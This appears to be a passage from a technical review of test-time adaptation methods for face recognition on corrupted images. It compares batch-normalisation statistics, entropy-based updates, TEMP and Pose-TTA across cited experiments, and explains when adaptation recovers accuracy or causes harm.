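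Raising the threshold does not solve the problem. The more severe the corruption, the less identity information p contains and the more the restorer must rely on the reference. If the corruption has erased identity completely, p is unrelated to r for everybody, so Anna and a stranger get the same score and no threshold can separate them. The restored image would still look like a sharp photograph of Anna, and a human examiner could accept it as easily as the network does.

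Identification has the same flaw. If investigators restore a surveillance image using a suspect's photograph as the reference, the search will favour that suspect. Restoring the image once for each person in the gallery would treat all candidates alike, but each candidate's own photograph would still inflate their score. The reference is independent of the claim only if it comes from another source, such as a clearer frame of the same person from the same video. In that case, the system can run recognition on the clearer frame instead.

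## How test-time adaptation works when there are no identity classes to predict

Test-time adaptation uses the unlabelled images a network receives after deployment to adjust the network to them, whereas restoration alters the images. It doesn't need the original training data, but it does need access to the network's internal layers, which customers of an online recognition service don't have. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) surveys more than 400 papers on the subject, but Seo and colleagues point out that most research concerns classification and little concerns faces.

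### Batch normalisation

Many recognition networks have batch normalisation layers between their convolutions. A convolution produces channels, each of which maps how strongly one learned pattern appears at every position in the image. For an activation z in one channel, the normalisation layer computes

ẑ = γ · (z − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

Here μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift. During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch of images. The training program also keeps running averages of them, and the finished network uses these stored values, so a person's embedding does not depend on who else is in the batch.

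Corruption can make the stored values wrong. Suppose a channel has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, and γ and β are both 1. If low contrast shrinks the standard deviation to 0.05, nearly all the layer's outputs lie between 0.9 and 1.1, whoever is in the picture. Later layers then receive almost the same input for every face, which is one way embeddings can collapse. Recomputing σ from the low-contrast images restores the usual spread.

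The simplest adaptation does just this. It replaces the stored mean and variance with those of the test batch, or blends the two. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, used the blend

μ̄ = N/(N + n) · μ_train + n/(N + n) · μ_test,

with the same weights for the variance. The test batch has n images, and N sets how many images the stored values count for. With N = 16, a batch of 48 gets three quarters of the weight and a single image gets about 6%. Seo and colleagues instead update a running average after each batch, with a momentum of typically 0.9 or 0.99. At 0.9, the training values still have 35% of the weight after ten batches.

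### Early results on photographs of objects

Schneider and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-C with a ResNet50 classifier that correctly classified 76.1% of clean images and 39.2% of corrupted ones. Using statistics from batches of eight images raised accuracy on corrupted images to 48.6%, recovering 25% of the accuracy lost to corruption. Using statistics from all 50,000 images with the same corruption and severity raised it to 50.7%, recovering 31%. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, independently reached 48.7% with 32 images.

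These gains vanished when Schneider and colleagues mixed different corruptions, and also for networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. Benz and colleagues' results for a small ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 also show how much the effect depends on the corruption. All figures are for severity level 3.

| Corruption | Stored statistics (%) | Test-batch statistics (%) | Network trained on this corruption (%) |
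|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 33.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 |
| Motion blur | 65.9 | 75.6 | 90.4 |
| Low contrast | 80.6 | 80.6 | 91.6 |
| Defocus blur | 83.1 | 83.0 | 91.7 |
| JPEG compression | 76.1 | 68.8 | 86.4 |
| Brightness | 90.4 | 82.6 | 91.6 |

Brightness corruption barely lowers this network's score, but adaptation then lowers it by nearly eight points, probably because 32 images give a rougher estimate of the mean and variance than the whole training set does. On clean ImageNet photographs, Schneider and colleagues found that this loss disappears as the batch grows. Adaptation may therefore correct for low contrast and defocus blur too, but the rough estimate cancels the gain and leaves those scores unchanged.

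Benz and colleagues also tested replacing only the mean or only the variance. On ImageNet-C, ResNet50 scored 37.2% with the new mean and 34.2% with the new variance, both worse than with no adaptation. They then adapted a ResNet50 for CIFAR-10 one third of its layers at a time. Adapting the first third produced all of the gain, raising accuracy from 74.0% to 83.7%, while adapting the last third added only half a point.

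### What new statistics can undo

The formulas suggest which corruptions this method should repair, but none of the experiments cited here has confirmed that the derivation below explains the measured gains.

Suppose a corruption turns every image x into ax + b, with the same positive a and the same b each time. A convolution with kernel k then gives

k ∗ (ax + b) = a(k ∗ x) + bS,

where S is the sum of the kernel's weights. If the channel had mean μ and standard deviation σ on clean images, it now has mean aμ + bS and standard deviation aσ. Normalising an activation with these new values gives

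(az + bS − aμ − bS)/(aσ) = (z − μ)/σ,

which is what the clean image would have produced. Both a and b have cancelled. If the first convolution leads straight into a normalisation layer, every later layer also receives its usual input, and the repair is complete apart from rounding and effects at the image border.

The contrast corruption does not quite fit this pattern. Its formula, x' = cx + (1 − c)m, uses the same scale c for every image, but the offset depends on the image's own mean m. The cancellation is complete in edge-detecting channels because their kernel weights sum to zero, which removes the offset. In channels that respond to brightness, the differences between light and dark photographs stay as large as before, while the pattern within each face shrinks by the factor c.

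Suppose that in such a channel the pattern within an image has a standard deviation of 1 and the image averages have a standard deviation of 0.5. At c = 0.05, the pattern's standard deviation falls to 0.05, while that of the averages stays at 0.5. New statistics then restore the facial pattern to only about a ninth of its normal strength, compared with a twentieth under the stored statistics. The new statistics therefore repair some channels completely but others only slightly.

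Instance normalisation, which computes a separate mean and variance for each image, would cancel both the scale and the offset, but it also discards real differences in brightness and contrast between images. When Benz and colleagues trained ResNet50 networks with it, accuracy on corrupted images was higher than with unadapted batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 (83.2% against 74.0%) but lower on ImageNet (34.4% against 40.2%). Contrast stretching also works one image at a time and needs no change to the network.

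Noise raises the variance of a channel. Normalizing with new statistics returns the activations to their normal range but does not change the ratio of noise to signal. The CIFAR-10 figures fit this, since adaptation nearly doubles accuracy on Gaussian noise, but accuracy remains 25 points below that of a network trained on the noise.

Blur multiplies each spatial frequency in the image by a different factor, which is close to zero for the finest detail. Batch normalisation has one scale per channel, and each channel responds to many frequencies, so it cannot reverse all these factors, and no rescaling can restore detail the blur has removed. On faces, Seo and colleagues measured their largest gain, 23 points, under severe low contrast and found no consistent gain under defocus blur.

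In *Test-time Similarity Modification for Person Re-identification toward Temporal Distribution Shift*, Adachi, Enomoto and colleagues (2024) studied person re-identification, which matches whole-body images of pedestrians from different cameras. On blurred images from the Market-1501 collection, computing new statistics from batches of 64 images raised the rank-1 rate from 45.5% to 78.8%. Clothing colours and body shape survive blur better than fine facial detail, so this method would probably recover less accuracy on faces.

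### Tent and the missing classifier

Tent, which Dequan Wang and others introduced in 2021, adds a small training step to the new statistics. It works on a classifier that gives each image a probability p_y for every class y, and measures the classifier's uncertainty by the entropy

H = −Σ_y p_y log p_y.

Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.80, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11. For each batch, Tent computes the average entropy and changes γ and β slightly to lower it. It keeps all other weights fixed, which limits how much of its training the network can lose. Tent lowers entropy because entropy and error tend to rise together as images become less familiar, so making predictions more confident may also make them more accurate.

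A deployed face network no longer has its identity classifier, so it produces no class probabilities whose entropy could be minimised. Putting the classifier back would make entropy minimisation possible, but it would push a stranger's embedding towards whichever training identity it resembled. The embeddings of two strangers who resembled the same training identity would therefore move closer together.

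Adachi and colleagues tried this for re-identification, using the classifier left over from training. On the blurred Market-1501 images, the rank-1 rate was 65.5%, which was better than no adaptation but 13 points worse than updating the statistics alone, so the entropy step made the results worse. In another test, the network adapted to two unfamiliar collections in turn and then returned to images like those it had trained on, where its rank-1 rate was 3.6%, compared with 89.8% without adaptation.

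### Entropy over the embedding's dimensions

Seo and colleagues keep Tent's formula and replace the classes with the dimensions of the embedding. If z is an embedding with D numbers, they compute

p_d = exp(z_d) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and H = −Σ_d p_d log p_d,

and change γ and β to lower the average H. This rewards embeddings that concentrate on a few dimensions.

It is hard to see why such embeddings should identify people better. Recognition depends on the angles between embeddings. Rotating all the embeddings together preserves those angles but changes this entropy. In two dimensions, for example, rotating the embedding (1, 0) by 45° raises its entropy from 0.58 to 0.69. The loss would therefore be lower for one of two sets of embeddings that lead to the same recognition decisions.

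The network can also lower the loss without helping recognition. Lengthening an embedding usually lowers its entropy but leaves its cosine similarities unchanged. Concentrating every face's embedding in the same dimension would also lower the entropy, but it would make all faces match. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 first would prevent the lengthening, but with 512 dimensions the entropy could then vary by only about 0.002, leaving the training step very little entropy to reduce.

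The benefit may therefore come mostly from the new statistics. Seo and colleagues report results only for the statistics and the entropy step together, so we can't tell from their experiments how much each contributes. Accuracy fell when they took more than one entropy step per batch, which is some evidence that entropy is not a good guide to identity. They say in the introduction that the method updates only the normalisation statistics, but their description of the method also includes γ and β.

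### Entropy over similarities to the gallery

Adachi and colleagues' own method, TEMP, measures uncertainty about which gallery image matches the probe. It compares the probe's embedding with the gallery, keeps the k most similar entries (they use k = 50) and converts their cosine similarities s_j into probabilities:

p_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_i exp(s_i).

The loss is the entropy of these probabilities plus a penalty, λ‖θ − θ₀‖², for moving the parameters θ away from their original values θ₀. TEMP changes only γ and β, not the stored mean and variance, so it can run on one image at a time.

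This objective is directly connected to recognition because it depends only on the similarities the system uses to decide. When the similarities differ little, the entropy is roughly log k minus half their variance. Lowering the entropy therefore spreads the similarities out, moving the probe closer to its best matches and away from the rest of the 50.

The table shows rank-1 rates for matching Gaussian-blurred probes to clean gallery images, averaged over five blur strengths. MSMT17 is another pedestrian dataset, and PersonX contains images of computer-generated people.

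| Collection | Clean (%) | Blurred, no adaptation (%) | Blurred, new statistics (%) | Blurred, TEMP (%) | Share of loss recovered by TEMP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 89.8 | 45.5 | 78.8 | 86.4 | 92 |
| MSMT17 | 65.4 | 25.4 | 41.6 | 52.9 | 69 |
| PersonX | 89.4 | 81.9 | 84.7 | 90.1 | 109 |

On PersonX, the adapted network did better on blurred probes than the original did on clean ones. TEMP evidently also fits the network to that particular gallery, so not all of its gain comes from correcting for blur. It increases computation time modestly, from 22.6 to 26.3 milliseconds per image in batches of 32.

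TEMP is harder to use for face recognition for two reasons. First, the person at a locked door may be a stranger, and the rank-1 rate only covers people in the gallery. TEMP would still move the stranger's embedding towards the most similar enrolled person, which could cause a false match. Second, a phone with one owner may hold a single template. With k = 1, the probability is always 1 and the entropy is always 0, so there is nothing to minimise. The system could also compare the probe with stored embeddings of other people, but Adachi and colleagues did not test this or try TEMP on faces.

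### Other objectives

Newer methods for classifiers focus more on embeddings but still rely on classes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Alignment and Uniformity for Test Time Adaptation*, keep a memory of earlier test images and pull each new embedding towards similar ones, but their method needs the classifier's predictions to group the embeddings. *FRET* (2025), which tries to remove redundancy between the features in an embedding, also describes the network as an encoder with a classification layer on top.

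*Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) describes T3A, a method that leaves the network unchanged and replaces each class's reference vector with the average embedding of test samples confidently assigned to that class. A face recognition system could similarly average confidently matched probes into a person's template. If the system confidently accepted an impostor, however, the template would shift toward the impostor's face and make that person more likely to be accepted again.

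Self-supervision does not require identity classes. Xiao and Snoek describe methods that give the network a second task during training, such as filling in hidden parts of an image, and keep training it on that task with the test images. The operator has to control the original training, and the approach can fail badly when images arrive in a stream. BNTA, a re-identification method whose second task uses the layout of the human body, had a rank-1 rate below 3% on all the corruptions that Adachi and colleagues tried. They attribute its poor streaming results to its need for many more training steps than a streaming test allows.

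### Templates from before the adaptation

The original network computed the templates, usually from clean photographs. After the network adapts, the system compares those templates with probe embeddings from what is in effect a different network.

New statistics alone do not necessarily cause a mismatch between the probe and the stored template. In the ideal case of ax + b, they give the corrupted probe the same activations that the original network gave the clean photograph, so the old template is still correct. Recomputing the template with the new statistics would be a mistake. At c = 0.05, for example, statistics from low-contrast images would enlarge a clean photograph's activations up to twentyfold.

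Changing γ and β is riskier, because the entropy over embedding dimensions does not keep new embeddings comparable with old ones. Suppose the updates rotate every probe's embedding by 30°. Probes would still match each other as well as before, so a test that passes both images through the adapted network would show no harm. But a genuine probe's similarity to its old template could fall from 0.7 to 0.25. Seo and colleagues corrupt the whole benchmark and appear to run both images of each pair through the adapted network, so their results do not cover matching against stored templates.

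Adachi and colleagues computed the gallery embeddings once, from clean images with the original network, and kept them fixed. New statistics and TEMP both improved recognition of blurred probes against these embeddings. TEMP has the advantage that its loss uses the stored embeddings directly, so training moves the probe embeddings towards them.

The alternative is to enrol everyone again after each adaptation, using the updated γ and β with the original statistics for clean photographs. The operator would have to keep the enrolment photographs, which many systems avoid for privacy reasons. Enrolling a gallery of one million people again would take more than six hours on one processor, at the 22.6 milliseconds per image that Adachi and colleagues measured without adaptation. If the network adapted with every batch, the new templates would be outdated almost at once, and each camera that adapted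 separately would need its own set of templates.

### Transformers without batch normalisation

Some recent recognition networks are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and turn each patch into a vector. They usually use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and variance across the numbers in each patch's vector. These values come from the current image, so there are no stored statistics to replace.

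Low contrast can still impair such a network. A standard transformer converts each patch x to a vector Wx and adds a fixed position vector p. If the image is scaled by a and offset by b, the result is a(Wx) + bW1 + p, where 1 is a patch of ones. At a = 0.05, the part that depends on the face's pattern shrinks to a twentieth of its size, while p stays the same, so p may dominate the sum that layer normalisation then rescales. This too is a derivation, and training on low-contrast images could reduce the problem.

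Schneider and colleagues also tested ResNet50 networks without batch normalisation. They used an error score on ImageNet-C that sets an older network, AlexNet, at 100, so lower is better. Two of these networks scored 72.0 and 72.4, while a ResNet50 with batch normalisation scored 76.7 before adaptation and 62.2 after it. They conclude that networks without batch normalisation still suffer from the shift in activations, but that the shift is harder to correct because the ordinary weights have absorbed it.

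Engineers can still train the scale and shift of the layer normalisation with a loss like TEMP's. *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* describes another option, FOA, as a method without gradients. FOA adds a few adjustable vectors to the transformer's input and searches for values that make predictions more certain and bring the mean and standard deviation of the features close to those of the training data. Matching the mean and standard deviation does not require classes, although making predictions more certain does. If corruption adds the same component to every embedding, as in the simple model of collapse, matching the mean would remove it. None of the face recognition studies cited here has tried this.

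### Test-time augmentation

Test-time augmentation leaves the network unchanged and processes several versions of the same image. A common form averages the embeddings of a photograph and its mirror image. *Test-Time Augmentation for Pose-invariant Face Recognition* (Jung, Jang and Chung, 2025) extends this to head pose with Pose-TTA, which generates extra views of a face.

To compare two photographs, Pose-TTA estimates how far each head is turned and selects the one closer to frontal. If the heads face opposite ways, it mirrors the more frontal photograph. A generative model called LivePortrait then redraws the more frontal face in the pose of the other, because turning a profile to the front would require the model to invent features that the photograph doesn't show. The system averages the embeddings of the original, the redrawn face and their mirror images, with a weight of 0.75 for real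 images and 0.25 for generated ones.

The gains are small. Across 14 networks, accuracy rose by an average of 0.72 points on CPLFW, a version of LFW with large differences in pose, and by 0.19 points on CFP-FP, which pairs frontal faces with profiles. Two networks trained only on synthetic faces gained the most. Without them, the average gains are 0.53 and 0.10 points. Every network improved on CPLFW, but three got slightly worse on CFP-FP. Accuracy changed little on collections of mostly frontal faces.

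Jung and colleagues also compared the two directions of turning a face, using one small network. Its accuracy on CPLFW was 87.0% without generated faces, 87.9% with Pose-TTA and 86.8% with profiles turned to the front. Using only the generated faces lowered accuracy to 85.8%, so even Pose-TTA loses some identity information. Copying the expression as well as the pose made the eyes, mouth and outline of the redrawn face more like those of the person in the other photograph. This could make an impostor look more like the enrolled person, which is a milder form of the problem with restoring a probe from a reference photograph.

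Pose-TTA works with transformers, though the one Jung and colleagues tested gained only about 0.1 points on CPLFW. The method needs both photographs when comparing them, so a stored template is not enough, and searching a large gallery would require generating a new face for every candidate. Jung and colleagues tested it on ordinary photographs without added noise or blur. Averaging several versions of one photograph would not remove noise as effectively as averaging separate photographs, because every version comes from the same noisy pixels.

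## What test-time adaptation recovers on corrupted faces, and when it does harm

The most detailed results on faces come from Seo and colleagues, who combine new batch normalisation statistics with an entropy step over the embedding's dimensions. Their method repairs much of the damage from severe low contrast and noise, has almost no effect on mild corruption, and often makes recognition of blurred images worse. They tested it under favourable conditions, with one type of corruption at a time and batches of at least 16 images. Studies of object recognition show how adaptation can fail when these conditions do not hold.

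### Ten corruptions at three severity levels

Standard face collections contain few elderly East Asian people, so Seo and colleagues collected ten photographs of each of 70 senior Korean celebrities. From these they formed 3,000 genuine and 3,000 impostor pairs and measured accuracy with the LFW protocol. They tested a large TopoFR model, which scored 99.18% on the clean pairs.

The experiments used ten of the 20 corruptions in Kang and colleagues' benchmark, at levels 1, 3 and 5. The table shows the results with one entropy step per batch of 48 images. Spatter imitates splashes of liquid on the lens.

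| Corruption | Change at level 1 (points) | Change at level 3 (points) | Level 5, unadapted (%) | Level 5, adapted (%) | Share of level 5 loss recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | +0.5 | +5.8 | 55.4 | 78.3 | 52 |
| Speckle noise | +0.1 | +6.1 | 62.6 | 79.6 | 46 |
| Gaussian noise | −0.1 | +3.8 | 60.7 | 73.8 | 34 |
| Frost | +0.1 | +0.6 | 82.8 | 83.9 | 7 |
| Facial distortion | −0.6 | −0.6 | 70.2 | 71.2 | 4 |
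| Colour saturation | −0.1 | −0.1 | 96.2 | 96.1 | −3 |
| Defocus blur | −0.9 | −6.0 | 65.6 | 63.9 | −5 |
| Pixelation | +0.2 | +0.1 | 89.8 | 89.3 | −5 |
| Spatter | −0.2 | −0.6 | 84.1 | 81.9 | −15 |
| Zoom blur | 0.0 | +0.1 | 92.4 | 90.4 | −30 |
| Average | −0.1 | +0.9 | 75.9 | 80.8 | 21 |

The average gain at level 5 comes entirely from low contrast and the two kinds of noise. On the other seven corruptions, adaptation lowers accuracy by an average of 0.6 points. The largest loss is on defocus blur at level 3, where accuracy falls from 78.6% to 72.6%.

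The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 41.5%. This is the relative gain for low contrast at level 5, where adaptation raises accuracy by 23 points from 55.4%. Guessing would score 50%, so the low starting point makes the relative gain sound more impressive than it is. After adaptation, the network still gets more than a fifth of the pairs wrong. The text also lists zoom blur among the corruptions with significant gains, but the paper's results show almost no change at levels 1 and 3 and a loss of two points at level 5.

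Small differences in these results mean little, because a change of 0.1 points corresponds to six pairs and the pairs are far from independent. Seventy people with ten photographs each can form only 3,150 genuine pairs, so the test uses nearly all of them, and each photograph appears in about 17 pairs on average.

The unadapted scores also vary within the paper. For the same network and collection, Seo and colleagues report 60.7% under level 5 Gaussian noise in the adaptation experiment and 64.7% in an earlier one. Different random noise cannot explain all such discrepancies, because scores also differ by two to four points for low contrast and defocus blur, which involve no randomness. If the higher score is the right baseline, the gain on Gaussian noise is 9 points instead of 13. An error of this size would not eliminate the gains on low contrast and speckle noise.

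### Larger batches help and extra steps hurt

Batch size made little difference on the Korean photographs. At level 5, average accuracy was 80.4% with batches of 16 and 80.8% with batches of 48.

Batch size mattered more on AgeDB-30, the dataset with large age differences, where Seo and colleagues used a smaller TopoFR network and compared batches of 48 and 256. The figures are averages over the same ten corruptions.

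| AgeDB-30 accuracy (%) | Unadapted | Batches of 48 | Batches of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 96.4 | 95.1 | 96.0 |
| Level 3 | 87.3 | 87.7 | 89.2 |
| Level 5 | 73.1 | 77.2 | 79.2 |

At level 1, adapting on batches of 48 images lowered accuracy on all ten corruptions, and adapting on batches of 256 lowered it on nine. The larger batches reduced the harm on mild corruption and increased the gain on severe corruption.

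On the Korean photographs, taking three entropy steps per batch of 48 gave lower accuracy than taking one, for every corruption at every level. At level 3, one step raised accuracy by an average of 0.9 points, while three lowered it by 0.9. On mildly corrupted images from CALFW, a version of LFW with larger age differences, ten steps left accuracy below the unadapted score for all ten corruptions.

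None of the experiments uses the new statistics without the entropy step. The closest evidence comes from *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026), which compared adaptation with and without that step on CIFAR-10 object photographs with 15 corruptions at five levels. New statistics alone raised average accuracy by 12.2 points, about 92% of the 13.3-point gain from Tent, which adds the entropy step. Tent's entropy step used real class probabilities, so the version for embeddings may contribute even less.

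Guha Majumdar and Saha also found that adaptation can do harm on mild corruption, though less often. New statistics alone lowered accuracy in 7 of the 75 combinations of corruption and level, and Tent lowered it in 6. All were mild or moderate cases of brightness, fog, low contrast or defocus blur, on which the unadapted network scored at least 90%. At the mildest brightness setting, the new statistics lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and Tent by 1.1.

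Adaptation is more likely to do this kind of harm to face networks because mild corruption lowers their accuracy only slightly. On the Korean photographs, the ten corruptions at level 1 lower accuracy by an average of only 1.4 points, so an adaptation step that adds even a small error can cancel out any accuracy it might recover.

### What happens to the distances

Seo and colleagues also measured the distances between embeddings at level 5, before and after adaptation. These show whether a corruption caused collapse or drift. A useful summary is the separation

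d = (m_i − m_g) / √((s_i² + s_g²)/2),

where m_i and m_g are the mean distances of impostor and genuine pairs, and s_i and s_g are their standard deviations. At d = 0 the two groups have the same average distance, and a larger d means less overlap between them. The separations below are calculated from the paper's means and deviations.

| Corruption | Genuine distance, before → after | Impostor distance, before → after | Separation, before → after |
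|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 0.11 → 0.75 | 0.12 → 0.90 | 0.14 → 1.50 |
| Speckle noise | 0.50 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.90 | 0.61 → 1.58 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.39 → 0.79 | 0.45 → 0.90 | 0.44 → 1.22 |
| Frost | 0.69 → 0.73 | 0.91 → 0.92 | 1.77 → 1.84 |
| Defocus blur | 0.45 → 0.75 | 0.54 → 0.83 | 0.74 → 0.66 |
| Zoom blur | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 2.80 → 2.52 |

Low contrast makes the embeddings collapse almost completely. Before adaptation, photographs of two different people (impostor pairs) are only 0.12 apart on average, and two photographs of the same person (genuine pairs) are 0.11 apart. Adaptation spreads the embeddings and moves impostor pairs further apart than genuine ones, so the separation rises about tenfold.

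Defocus blur also brings all the faces close together, and adaptation spreads them out again. Impostor distances rise from 0.54 to 0.83, but genuine distances rise slightly more, so the separation falls. This fits the earlier argument that new statistics cannot restore detail the blur has removed. An operator who looked only at impostor distances might conclude that adaptation had worked.

The separation d predicts the measured accuracy to within about three points for all ten corruptions, before and after adaptation. If the distances in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the best possible threshold gives an accuracy of Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For low contrast after adaptation, this formula gives 77%, and Seo and colleagues measured 78%. Adaptation increases the separation for the five corruptions on which accuracy rises, and reduces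 it for the other five.

The paper's other set of distances, from unadapted images in the CPLFW collection, fails this check. The distances for severe zoom blur imply an accuracy of 56%, but the measured accuracy was 85%. For several other corruptions, the implied and measured accuracies differ by more than ten points, so some columns may be mislabeled. The distances for frost do match the measured accuracy, and they show drift. Genuine pairs move from 0.56 apart on clean images to 0.80, while impostor pairs stay above 0.9. On the Korean photographs, adaptation hardly changes the distances under frost and recovers only 7% of the lost accuracy. Adaptation may therefore help more against collapse than against drift, although frost is only one corruption and also covers part of the face.

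In most cases, adaptation moves both same-person and different-person pairs further apart. This shift does not show in LFW accuracy, but it matters for any system with a fixed threshold.

### One face at a time

A phone or door camera usually captures one person at a time, whereas a laboratory can supply 48 corrupted faces at once. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, identify small batches as one of three common conditions in which test-time adaptation becomes unstable. In their tests on ImageNet-C, a ResNet50 with batch normalisation lost accuracy sharply when Tent used batches of fewer than eight images.

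With a single image, the network can still compute a mean and variance for most layers from the different positions within that image, but these values reflect the particular photograph as much as the corruption. The problem is worse in networks that apply batch normalisation to the finished embedding, where each channel has only one value per image. With a batch of one, that value is its own mean, so subtracting the mean leaves zero and every face gets the same embedding. With a batch of two, the normalised values in each channel are +1 for one image and −1 for the other, so the two embeddings point in opposite directions, apart from the learned shift, even if both show the same person.

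In *The Batch Size Can Be One*, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested Tent on CIFAR-10 images corrupted at level 5. When Tent updated a batch-normalised network after every image, the network scored 46.7%. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested a network of the same design at the same level, and it scored 56.5% without adaptation and 81.4% when Tent used batches of 200. Tent can therefore add about 25 points or subtract about ten, depending on the batch size. The two studies may have used different trained weights, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

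The simplest remedy is to give the current image little weight, either by blending new statistics with stored ones, as Schneider and colleagues do, or by keeping a running average, as Seo and colleagues do. Both methods adapt slowly when the corruption changes.

Another remedy is to use a network with group normalisation or layer normalisation, which calculates its statistics separately for each image. Niu and colleagues found such networks much less sensitive to batch size, but the entropy step can still fail. With a group-normalised ResNet50 at level 5, they found that Tent did worse than no adaptation. In *Feature Augmentation based Test-Time Adaptation*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) report the same contrast on ImageNet-C, where Tent raised average accuracy from 31.7% to 43.2% with batch normalisation but lowered it from 30.6% to 28.0% with group normalisation. An operator would also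 have to replace or retrain a face network that uses batch normalisation.

Hwang and colleagues designed OriTTA for single images. Before deployment, it uses the network's classifier to calculate an ideal position for each class among the network's features. When an image arrives, OriTTA moves the image's features towards the ideal position of the predicted class, but only if they are already close to it. On the CIFAR-10 test, it scored 73.4%, against 46.7% for Tent. But OriTTA needs a classifier, which a deployed face network lacks. Seo and colleagues did not test batches smaller than 16, so their method's performance on single faces is unknown.

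### Mixed corruptions

Niu and colleagues' second condition is a batch that mixes several types of corruption. A batch normalisation layer has only one mean and one variance per channel, so it must apply the same correction to every image.

Suppose that half the images in a batch are clean and half have very low contrast. In one channel, both halves have the same mean activation, but the standard deviation is 1 for the clean images and 0.05 for the low-contrast ones. The standard deviation of the whole batch is then about 0.71. Dividing by this value makes the clean activations 1.4 times too strong and raises the low-contrast ones only from 5% to 7% of their normal strength, so adaptation disturbs the clean images while hardly helping the low-contrast ones.

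Experiments show the same effect. Schneider and colleagues' gains from new statistics vanished when they mixed the corruptions. Niu and colleagues found that a batch-normalised ResNet50 was consistently less accurate when it adapted to a mixture of 15 corruptions than when it adapted to each one separately. Networks with group or layer normalisation did almost as well on the mixture in some settings, including Tent with a vision transformer at level 3.

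Niu and colleagues point out that each distribution of images should ideally have its own statistics. A face recognition system could approximate this by keeping separate statistics for each camera, since images from one camera often have similar noise and focus. This would not help if the corruption changed from one visitor to the next, for example because some were moving and others were standing still. Seo and colleagues applied one corruption at one level in each test, so their results don't show how much mixing corruptions harms face recognition, or whether separate statistics would prevent that harm.

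Sharing statistics also creates a security problem, since hostile images in a batch can affect other people's results.

### Long runs of the same person

Video is also difficult because consecutive frames usually show the same person, so the batch statistics depend on that person as well as on the corruption. If a channel has an average activation of 0 over the whole population and 1.5 for Anna, a batch containing only Anna has a mean of 1.5. Subtracting that mean makes Anna look average in that channel. If the network also normalises the finished embedding, the subtraction removes Anna's average embedding, which identifies her, and leaves mostly the variation between frames, such as changes in pose and light.

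This example is a derivation, and none of the face studies cited here has measured the effect. Hwang and colleagues tested a close equivalent in object recognition, using streams where all the images of one class arrive together and updating the model on one image at a time. The table gives average accuracy on ImageNet-C at level 5 for a vision transformer that was reset to its original state before each new corruption. EATA and SAR are versions of entropy minimisation that skip uncertain images, and DeYO also checks whether a prediction depends on the shape of the object.

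| Method | Images in random order (%) | One class after another (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 51.0 | 51.1 |
| EATA | 62.2 | 45.6 |
| SAR | 57.8 | 44.6 |
| DeYO | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| OriTTA | 65.6 | 66.2 |

This transformer has no batch statistics, so the accuracy losses for EATA and SAR come from the parameter updates. Training repeatedly on one class can fit the network to that class and make it worse on the others. The order of the images did not affect Tent and DeYO in this test.

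OriTTA stores one recent image for each predicted class. Every 30 images, it moves up to 20 of the stored classes back towards their ideal positions, so classes that have not appeared for a while still influence the network. Niu and colleagues use a similar memory in SAR², an extension of SAR, but store the average features of each class instead of images. They report that SAR² gains 21.9 points over SAR on long streams with unbalanced classes.

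*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) proposes another way to balance the classes, by limiting the influence of classes the network predicts too often. The method did well with batches of one image, but according to the paper, its estimate of the class distribution can deteriorate when the classes are unbalanced or far outnumber the images in a batch. Face recognition often meets both conditions, because the same person appears in many frames and the gallery may contain thousands of people.

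A face system could make its adaptation statistics more representative by storing recent embeddings from different people, without identifying them, or by using only one frame from each video track. Seo and colleagues do not state the order of their images or how many people each batch contained, so their results do not show how sensitive the face method is to consecutive images of the same person.

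### Collapse over long streams

Entropy minimisation can also damage a network gradually. Each update makes the network's predictions more confident, including the wrong ones, and later updates reinforce these errors. In the worst case, a classifier assigns almost every image to the same class. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* attributes this failure to groups of features from different classes merging. In face recognition, the equivalent would be that embeddings of different people move closer together until impostor pairs match.

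Hwang and colleagues tested each method on 15 corruptions in sequence, updating a group-normalised ResNet50 after each of 750,000 images without resetting it between corruptions. Tent scored 12.4% on the first corruption and 0.7% on the second. DeYO averaged 42.9% with resets between corruptions and 12.5% without them. OriTTA, which can detect collapse and reset itself, fell from an average of 49.6% to 40.8% in the same comparison.

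Collapse can also depend on chance. Hwang and colleagues repeated the fog test 100 times with the images in different random orders. With DeYO, accuracy fell below 5% in 66 of the runs. Two newer methods, SaTeen and ReCAP, collapsed in 62 and 33 runs, respectively. Tent collapsed every time, and EATA, SAR and OriTTA never did. A single successful trial is therefore weak evidence that an adaptive system is safe to deploy.

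Other experiments found no collapse. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran Tent on 256 batches of CIFAR-10 images, cycling through six corruptions at level 5. Accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 74.4% at first to 76.4% when the noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions. In Hwang and colleagues' long test of the vision transformer, Tent's average accuracy fell only from 51.0% to 47.9%. These experiments differ in network type, number of classes, batch size and number of updates, so no stream length is known to be safe for every system.

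The face experiments provide little evidence about long-term use. Their 6,000 pairs contain 12,000 images, which fill only 250 batches of 48, and a busy entrance could produce more than that in a day.

Using new statistics without the entropy step is the safest remedy. The network replaces its statistics with those of each new batch and carries nothing over, so errors cannot build up. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's long test, this version scored 72.46% both times Gaussian noise appeared. On CIFAR-10 images, average accuracy was about one point lower without the entropy step.

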